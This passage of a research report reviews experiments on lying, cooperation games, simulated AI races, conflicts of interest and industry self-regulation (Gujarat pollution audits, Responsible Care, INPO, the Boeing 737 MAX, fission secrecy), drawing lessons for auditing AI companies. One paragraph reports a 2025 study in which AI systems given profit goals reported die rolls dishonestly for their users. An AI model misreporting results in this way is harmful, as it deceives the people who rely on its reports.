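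The chance of exposure seems to matter more than the size of the prize. In *Incentives and cheating*, Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy offered participants between $1 and $50 for reporting that they had rolled a five on a die. As in earlier studies, people did not lie more for larger prizes. They then asked other participants to think of a number before rolling and to report whether they had guessed correctly. No one else could know what number a participant had thought of, and people lied more, especially when the prize was large. Some of the honesty in ordinary die-roll experiments may therefore come from a vague fear of being found out.

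Abeler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from new experiments with over 1,600 people. Participants exaggerated less when a computer recorded the true result. They also lied more when a lie was easier to believe. Raising the share of winning draws from 10% to 60% increased the share of participants who lied by almost 30 percentage points. By the same logic, people might be most tempted to falsely claim that a new AI model is safe when nearly every earlier model was harmless, because few would doubt the claim.

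People can also avoid lying by not learning the truth. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let participants choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants did not know which option was better for the stranger, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Almost half never clicked, and most participants whose $6 option was worse for the stranger took it. A company that skips a test for dangerous abilities can likewise say truthfully later that it knew of no danger.

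Acting through someone else has a similar effect. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber found in 2010 that people who hired an agent to share money with a stranger tended to pick agents who gave little, so the strangers received less than when people decided themselves. Delegating to an AI system can also reduce honesty. In die-roll experiments that Nils Köbis and his colleagues published in 2025, about 95% of people were honest when they reported the result themselves. Others had an AI system report it and chose a goal for the system, anywhere between accuracy and profit. This let them seek profit without telling the system to lie, and fewer than one in six chose full honesty.

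The evidence is mixed on whether dishonesty spreads when people learn that others cheat. Abeler and colleagues shifted participants' beliefs about how many others would claim the high prize by more than 20 percentage points, but this did not change what participants reported. However, the sociologist Heiko Rauhut found in 2013 that people who had underestimated how much others lied became more dishonest when they learned the truth, while those who had overestimated it became more honest. So if outsiders assume that every AI company breaks its promises, publishing a reliable record of which ones do could improve behaviour.

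Cheating together is a clearer danger. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs roll a die in turn, and the second person saw the first's report before rolling. They were paid only when both reported the same number. Honest reports would have matched about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported a match in over 80% of rounds. Each person could see the lie as a favour to the other.

### The retracted signature study

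In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that simply having people sign a form at the top before filling it in, rather than at the bottom afterwards, made them more honest. Their most striking evidence came from odometer readings that customers had reported to an American car insurer. Customers had a reason to understate the figure, because driving less can mean a lower premium. Those who signed at the top seemed to have driven about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom, which suggested that they had lied less.

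The five authors and two colleagues reported in 2020 that they could not reproduce the effect in new experiments, and they published the insurance data. The following year, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data. Real mileages cluster around a typical value, with a few people driving much further, but in this data about as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. People also tend to round numbers they write by hand, but the later odometer readings showed no sign of rounding.

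The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them. In 2023 Data Colada presented evidence that someone had also altered data from another experiment in the paper, which Gino had run. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies.

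Expert reviewers and eminent co-authors had not noticed the fabrication, and the paper influenced researchers and officials for nine years. Outsiders exposed the fabrication once they had the raw data. Someone checking an AI company's safety tests would also need the raw data, because a published summary may look sound even when the tests are not.

Other findings about honesty have also failed to replicate. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that people cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but 19 laboratories that repeated the experiment found no such effect in 2018. Dozens of separate teams have found that most people forgo much of what they could gain by lying, so we can be much more confident in that finding than in simple tricks for making people more honest.

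### Paying for a common good

Honest people may still refuse to make sacrifices for a group. Economists study this with public goods games, which are prisoner's dilemmas for more than two players. In a well-known version from 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Every unit a student paid into a common project returned 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 units but the student who paid got back only 0.4. If everyone contributed everything, each student ended the round with 32 units, but a student who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything would end with 44.

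The groups changed every round, so that no student met another twice. In the sixth and last round, 59% of the students gave nothing. In another six rounds, students could see what each member had given and pay to punish anyone in the group. Each unit spent on punishment took three from the person punished. In the last round with punishment, 78% of the students gave at least 15 of their 20 units.

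Most of the students (84%) punished someone at least once, even though they would never meet that person again and so could not benefit in later rounds. Many people apparently dislike free riders enough to pay to punish them. This willingness could help enforce a safety agreement, but the students saw exactly what everyone had contributed, whereas AI companies often cannot see how careful their rivals are.

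Punishment works better in some places than in others. In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world. In some of them, including Athens and Muscat, participants often punished the people who had given the most, and contributions rose little. Punishment also uses up money, which can leave groups worse off at first. In a 50-round game, however, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found that the gains from cooperation eventually outweighed this cost.

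### Talk and promises

In 2010, Daniel Balliet reviewed dozens of experiments and found that letting people communicate increased cooperation considerably, and more so face to face than in writing. Simple game theory predicts instead that communication will not help in a public goods game or a prisoner's dilemma, because a player can promise to cooperate and then earn more by breaking the promise.

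Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied promises in 2006 using a game in which the first player could settle for $5 each or trust the second player. The second player could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. Without messages, 44% of the second players cooperated by taking the $10. When second players could first send a message, many promised to cooperate, and 67% of all second players did.

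People might keep a promise because they don't want to disappoint someone, or because they feel bound by their own word. Christoph Vanberg separated these motives in 2008 by giving some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The new partner had often received a promise from someone else and expected cooperation just as much. Players still cooperated with partners who had received someone else's promise much less often than with people they had made a promise to themselves. If company leaders behave similarly, a safety promise may weaken when the person who made it leaves, even though the public still relies on it.

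The British television programme *Golden Balls* offers a rare test of honesty with large sums. Two contestants talked and then each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. If both chose to split, they shared it. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler found that 53% of contestants chose to split. In a later analysis, Uyanga Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder found that plain promises to split were more reliable than vague or conditional ones. Contestants who intended to steal seem to have preferred words they could later defend as true. For the same reason, a company's pledge to test "where appropriate" may deserve less confidence than an unconditional one.

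Talk can also help people agree on a lie. Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig had people report a die roll alone and then as members of a group of three who could chat first. The share of participants who lied rose from about 60% to almost 90%. A group's makeup may matter too, since Andreas Roider and his co-authors found more lying in all-male and mixed groups than in all-female ones.

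### Groups that lose everything if they miss a target

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and his colleagues designed a group game with dangerous climate change in mind. Six students each received €40 and in each of ten rounds could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it did not, the whole group ran a risk of losing all its remaining money, whereas in an ordinary public goods game a group that gives too little only earns less.

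A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. The table compares this with what a student could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Risk of losing everything if the group misses the target | Expected amount kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 90% risk, every group had a strong interest in reaching the target, yet half of them failed. Those groups paid in €113 on average, so they lost almost everything because they were short by about a euro per person. Many students had apparently waited for others to make up the difference.

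Non-binding pledges can help groups reach a shared target. Alessandro Tavoni and his colleagues ran a similar game in 2011 with a 50% risk of loss. Five of ten groups reached the target when members could not communicate, and seven of ten did when members could announce how much they intended to give. When some members started with less money than others, pledges raised the number of successful groups from two in ten to six in ten.

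The students in these games knew where the danger began. In an experiment published in 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg made that point uncertain for some groups. Each group had ten students, who could each contribute up to 20 chips to prevent a catastrophe that would cost every member €15. Members could make proposals and pledges beforehand. When everyone knew that 150 chips would prevent the catastrophe, eight of ten groups contributed enough. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups typically contributed fewer than 100, which made the catastrophe certain.

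The students' incentives explain the collapse. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips, one more chip saves its owner €15. If the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to its owner, but half of each student's chips cost €1 apiece to give. Uncertainty about the size of the loss was much less harmful than uncertainty about the threshold.

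In a 2014 follow-up study, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often cooperated again if the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. Nobody knows at what level of ability an AI system would become uncontrollable, so AI companies are closer to the groups that failed. Research that estimates this level more precisely could therefore help companies cooperate, as well as help each of them judge the risk.

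### Races and crises in simulated AI development

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired 338 people recruited online to play as competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid a few pence more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2.

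Unsafe choices gave the winner a chance of losing all their earnings from the race. For a winner who always chose unsafe development, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no visible effect, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task also did not predict how they behaved.

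The rival's most recent choice predicted behaviour better. Players' odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high after the rival had chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers found both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so other teams need to test them again. The rival's choice also may not have caused the player's response, because both depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

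Reckless players in this game risked only their own winnings. The wallet study suggests that people might be more careful if a setback also hurt others, but they might instead be less careful because they would bear only part of the harm.

Simulation games with experts are more realistic than controlled experiments, but they give researchers less control. In one tabletop game, players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. The organisers of 43 sessions reported that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises by the research organisation RAND in which participants advised the American government after a breakthrough in AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive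 response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that governments in a simulated crisis depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow. Such games are better at revealing problems that planners have overlooked than at estimating how often those problems would occur, because the organisers write the scenario and the players don't face the real consequences of their choices.

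### Small stakes and second chances

The largest prize in the die-roll studies was about $50, and the fullest wallet held less than $100, while a frontier AI company may gain billions of dollars from a release. The jackpots on *Golden Balls* were also tiny by comparison, and the contestants played in front of an audience. No experiment can show how people behave when billions of dollars depend on a lie that outsiders may never discover. The finding that larger prizes tempt people more when exposure is impossible is a reason for caution.

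Most experiments also last an hour or less, and it is unclear how experience changes people's behavior. Among 111 people who took part in the Zurich die-roll experiments a second time, only an estimated 27% were honest, and up to 42% lied as much as they could. Abeler and colleagues found the opposite across many studies, where people who reported more than once made lower claims. Company leaders make similar decisions for years, so they could become used to bending the truth or more careful of their reputations.

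In public goods games, repetition lets people punish and improve. A group that cooperates badly in the first round loses a little money and tries again. The worst AI accidents might not allow a second round, so the closer comparison is with Milinski's and Barrett's games, in which many groups failed.

Punishment is also easier in a laboratory than between states. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, a computer imposed every penalty immediately, and the punished person could not retaliate. When Nikos Nikiforakis allowed retaliation in a 2008 study, people punished free riders less and cooperation declined. A powerful state that faces sanctions for breaking an AI agreement can usually retaliate.

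## Conflicts of interest and self-regulation in other industries

Most experiments on honesty give people a reason to lie, but a stake in the answer can also cause motivated reasoning in honest people. Economists have measured this effect in mock lawsuits and advice games, and medical researchers have looked for it in drug trial results. Several industries have tried to guard against it, with very uneven success.

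### The same evidence seen from two sides

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues paired students as opponents in a lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Each student read the same 27 pages about the case and guessed how much a judge had awarded, and then the pair tried to settle. The students earned a bonus if their guess was close, so they had no reason to state a number they didn't believe. Even so, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants' on average. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

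*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes another version of the experiment, which tested when the bias arises. Some students learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only afterwards. About 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew their side first, compared with 6% when they learned it later. People apparently interpret evidence in their own favour as they read it, but find it harder to change a judgement they have already made. An engineer who sees a model's test results after months of preparing its launch is in a similar position to the students who knew their side first.

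The bias extends to what people consider fair. In an earlier study, David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people how much ten hours of work deserved, given that someone had earned $25 for seven hours of the same work. People who had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, and people who had worked the seven said $30.29. Companies or governments negotiating a joint slowdown could likewise fail to agree because each side sincerely believes its own proposal is the fair one.

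Spamann (2024) notes that other researchers replicated the lawsuit result in 2019. Practising lawyers also predict outcomes that favour their own side, though some may have chosen that side because they believed in it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also found that in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, each side tended to compare its district with others whose salaries supported its case. Negotiators may have done this tactically, so the experiments are better evidence of sincere bias.

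Telling students about the bias did not help. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating did help. Among 49 pairs of business students, this cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses from about $22,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. An AI company could easily do the same by having the people who want to release a model write down the best reasons not to. But both students in a pair lost money when talks failed, so they gained from seeing the case more clearly, while a company's leaders may not gain from seeing the reasons against a release.

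### Who pays for the research

Drug companies fund many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-funded ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the difference in results and low for the difference in conclusions.

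Companies may pay for trials mainly when a product already looks promising, which could innocently explain some of this gap. That explanation works less well when companies test their drugs against each other. In 2006 Stephan Heres and his colleagues reviewed trials that directly compared newer antipsychotic drugs and found that 90% of the company-funded ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on who paid.

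The usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the difference. Industry-funded studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence the outcome, including the choice of question, selective reporting and favourable "spin" in the conclusions. A company might compare its drug with a poorly chosen dose of a rival's drug and still run the trial correctly. Similarly, an auditor who checks only whether an AI company ran its safety tests correctly could miss bias in which tests the company chose to run or publish.

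Medicine has a partial remedy for conflicts of interest. Since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to register a trial before it starts, which makes it harder to change the question or hide the result. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government and found that 57% of those published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of later ones, whose researchers had to register their main measure in advance. Other things also changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Because these trials were publicly funded, money is evidently not the only thing that makes researchers hope for a certain answer.

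### Why disclosure can make advice worse

The most common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. All guessers were paid more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid more when the guess was accurate, but others were paid more when it was too high, and only some of their guessers knew about this incentive.

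| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by another $4, and guessers did not discount it enough to offset the increase. Their average guess in the last column looks accurate only because people generally underestimated the value of the jars. Individual guesses were more scattered, so guessers made larger errors and earned less.

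In his dissertation, Cain describes a second experiment, with 261 people and real house prices, that avoided this underestimation. Each guesser also kept the same adviser for all four houses, which gave advisers a reputation to protect. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they earned more for accuracy, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict of interest, and $255,000 when they had to disclose the conflict in their own handwriting.

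Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect the recipient to discount their advice. They may also feel less guilty because they have given a warning. In later experiments, some recipients even felt pressure to follow the advice, because rejecting it would look like an accusation.

Other researchers have found that disclosing conflicts of interest helps when people get feedback or can punish bad advisers. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so advice outside it was plainly dishonest. But a doctor who prescribes too many opioids may sincerely believe the patients need them. If they are right, disclosure works better against lying than against motivated reasoning.

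Disclosure can still help by discouraging people from accepting conflicts of interest. Carnegie Mellon University describes a 2014 study in which 97 pairs of participants did a task with dots on a grid, and disclosure again had a harmful effect. When advisers in further experiments could choose whether to accept a conflict, those who would have to disclose it often declined. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports mixed evidence from medicine. A Massachusetts law requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, including generic ones. A federal law hardly changed the average payment, and companies paid more to fewer doctors.

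Many people who assess AI models own shares in the company that built them. Disclosing this would give outsiders a reason for caution but would not make the assessments more accurate.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The strongest evidence on changing a checker's incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, often less than honest measurements would cost, and some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

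Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants paid.
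- They sent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings.

Near the end of the experiment, engineers also rechecked plants that had kept the old system. Their results differed most clearly from the auditors' for particles in chimney smoke, which could not legally exceed 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

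| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' smoke readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked smoke readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% in Gujarat under a system that assigned auditors to plants instead of letting plants hire them. Many audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that hired it. The old system's main problem was therefore its incentives, and Gujarat did not need to find more honest auditors.

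Pollution fell too, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports probably had little effect on the other plants because the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for smaller violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

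Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The experiment was also too short to show whether plants would eventually find ways to corrupt the new system. They tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat later adopted random assignment and rechecks, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, dates the revised rules to January 2015.

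### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Voluntary Codes*, a collection edited by Kernaghan Webb, quotes the head of Canada's chemical producers' association, who feared that when any firm mishandled chemicals, "we will all be tarred by the same brush." Jennifer Nash found that trade associations adopt environmental codes mainly in industries the public distrusts.

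The American association launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1989. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that no outsider had to verify the assessments and that the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

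Supporters of the chemical industry's voluntary code hoped that shame, shared values and the exchange of good ideas would be enough to make it work. Critics expected careless companies to join for the good name and do little. King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that members had reduced their pollution more slowly. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that the sample contained 1,500 companies and that the comparison allowed for plant size and products. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and they may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, so the code did not necessarily slow members' progress, but there is no sign that it sped it up.

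The industry had a reason to write a code because its companies shared a reputation, but each company had little reason to follow it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry bears much of the harm when self-regulation fails, so an individual firm can leave the effort to others. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) also found that collective action problems weakened Responsible Care in Australia.

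The American programme has since added third-party audits. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), nearly 1,200 facilities undergo these audits, and members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. These are the industry's own figures and include no comparison with non-members, so they do not show that the audits caused the reduction.

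### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island that March, to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry.

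Teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which include engineers from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but chief executives see each other's at an annual meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must help to pay, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million per reactor.

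Embarrassment did not always make plants improve. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's backing.

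Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator had also tightened its rules, and no comparable group of reactors went without inspections. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that both INPO and the regulator had missed. Acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

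Most of INPO's founders were local monopolies, so they could exchange information about safety without losing customers to each other. Few industries have this advantage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete directly and guard their technology. AI companies also compete directly and guard their technology.

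### Confidential reports and delegated certification

Aviation has produced both a widely admired system for learning from mistakes and a notorious failure of delegated oversight. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, because its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but United had warned only its own pilots.

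The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their errors. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though this does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

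These reports can reveal a confusing instruction or a badly designed switch before it kills anyone. They cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report it. The system works because pilots share the danger and usually have no wish to hide an honest mistake if they won't be punished for it. It would work less well with a company that profits from hiding its mistakes, so regulators may have to make such companies report their incidents.

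The FAA has also long relied on manufacturers' employees to certify parts of new aircraft. Before 2009, the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing, and they reported directly to the agency. After that, Boeing selected and supervised them. In 2011, under pressure from a more efficient Airbus model, Boeing decided to update its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The resulting 737 MAX included software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

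All four explanations for a skipped safety test appear in this case. Boeing was under competitive pressure. Its engineers assumed that pilots would react correctly within about four seconds, although a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten in a simulator. The company also had a financial stake in avoiding simulator training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

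A 2020 congressional investigation found that 39% of the Boeing certifiers who responded to a 2016 survey had perceived potential undue pressure. The regulator, the FAA, also made serious mistakes. After the first 737 MAX crash, its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if it wasn't fixed, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

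Defenders of delegation can point out that airliners became extremely safe during the decades the FAA relied on it. In 2019 the agency's acting head said that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but gave the FAA a say in choosing the certifiers and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

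Of these cases of self-regulation, INPO is the most encouraging and Responsible Care in the 1990s is the most discouraging. Frontier AI companies have something in common with both.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident harms the others | Yes, partly by law | Yes, through reputation | Probably, through reputation and new rules |
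| Firms compete for the same customers | Rarely | Often | Intensely |
| Outsiders check each firm | Yes, through a joint body | Not under the code | Company-hired auditors in the US, officials in the EU |
| Penalties for falling short | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, action by the regulator | None in practice | Fines and market restrictions in the EU, none under the US accord |

No law makes one AI company pay for another's accident. A careful company might win customers if a rival's model caused harm, though a large enough disaster could bring severe restrictions on the whole industry. A shared insurance fund like the nuclear industry's would give AI companies more reason to watch each other, but it could do little about a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The law behind the nuclear fund also caps what operators owe after an accident, and critics call that cap a subsidy.

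Companies may also need legal permission to discipline each other. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties that members of an industry can impose on one another.

The way auditors are paid would be easier to change. The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old ones, since each depends on the company it examines. Companies could pay into a common fund instead, and a government could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Duflo and her colleagues suggest keeping auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business, as they probably would in AI.

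Rechecking an audit would be harder for an AI model than for a chimney, where two engineers who measure the same smoke should get similar results. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous, so an auditor whose finding differs from the second team's may have been careless, biased or unlucky. A bonus for agreement could also encourage both teams to run the same inadequate tests.

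Even accurate audits need someone to act on them. The EU has the legal power to act, but few staff. In the United States, the accord lets the companies decide how to respond to a bad result. In Gujarat, the plants that expected no serious penalty kept polluting about as much as before.

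## When scientists have held back research

Scientists have a better reputation for voluntary restraint than the chemical companies behind Responsible Care, because they have several times agreed to postpone experiments or withhold results when no law required it. The lessons for other dangerous technologies depend on who asked for the restraint, what scientists had to give up, who refused and what ended it.

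### Secrecy about nuclear fission

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it would start a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a reaction for more than five years. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard urged his colleagues there to keep their work on it secret.

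In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next from private papers and interviews. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was studying the same question, and said he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

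That same week, Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi now reluctantly agreed to delay his group's papers. Szilard's friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but postpone printing and share the results privately. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington supported the plan, and so did Niels Bohr of Denmark, despite his doubts. Joliot cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because the American press had already reported similar work. His team then published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

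Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official history, traces Joliot's refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he expected other laboratories to publish first if he waited, which could have cost him the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. He also thought a bomb was many years away. Principle, competitive pressure and an honest misjudgement all led him to refuse. He had made no promise to break, but his refusal was enough to defeat the plan, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

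Szilard had more success the following year. He withheld a paper of his own which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide this result, but agreed when a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually asked him too. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

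In June 1940, two physicists in California published the first step towards making plutonium without realising it could lead to a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist who chaired a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium, was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised that authors would eventually get credit, with the original date. Within a few weeks his committee was withholding every sensitive American paper on the subject. The government took no part, and an admiral had told the scientists they could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

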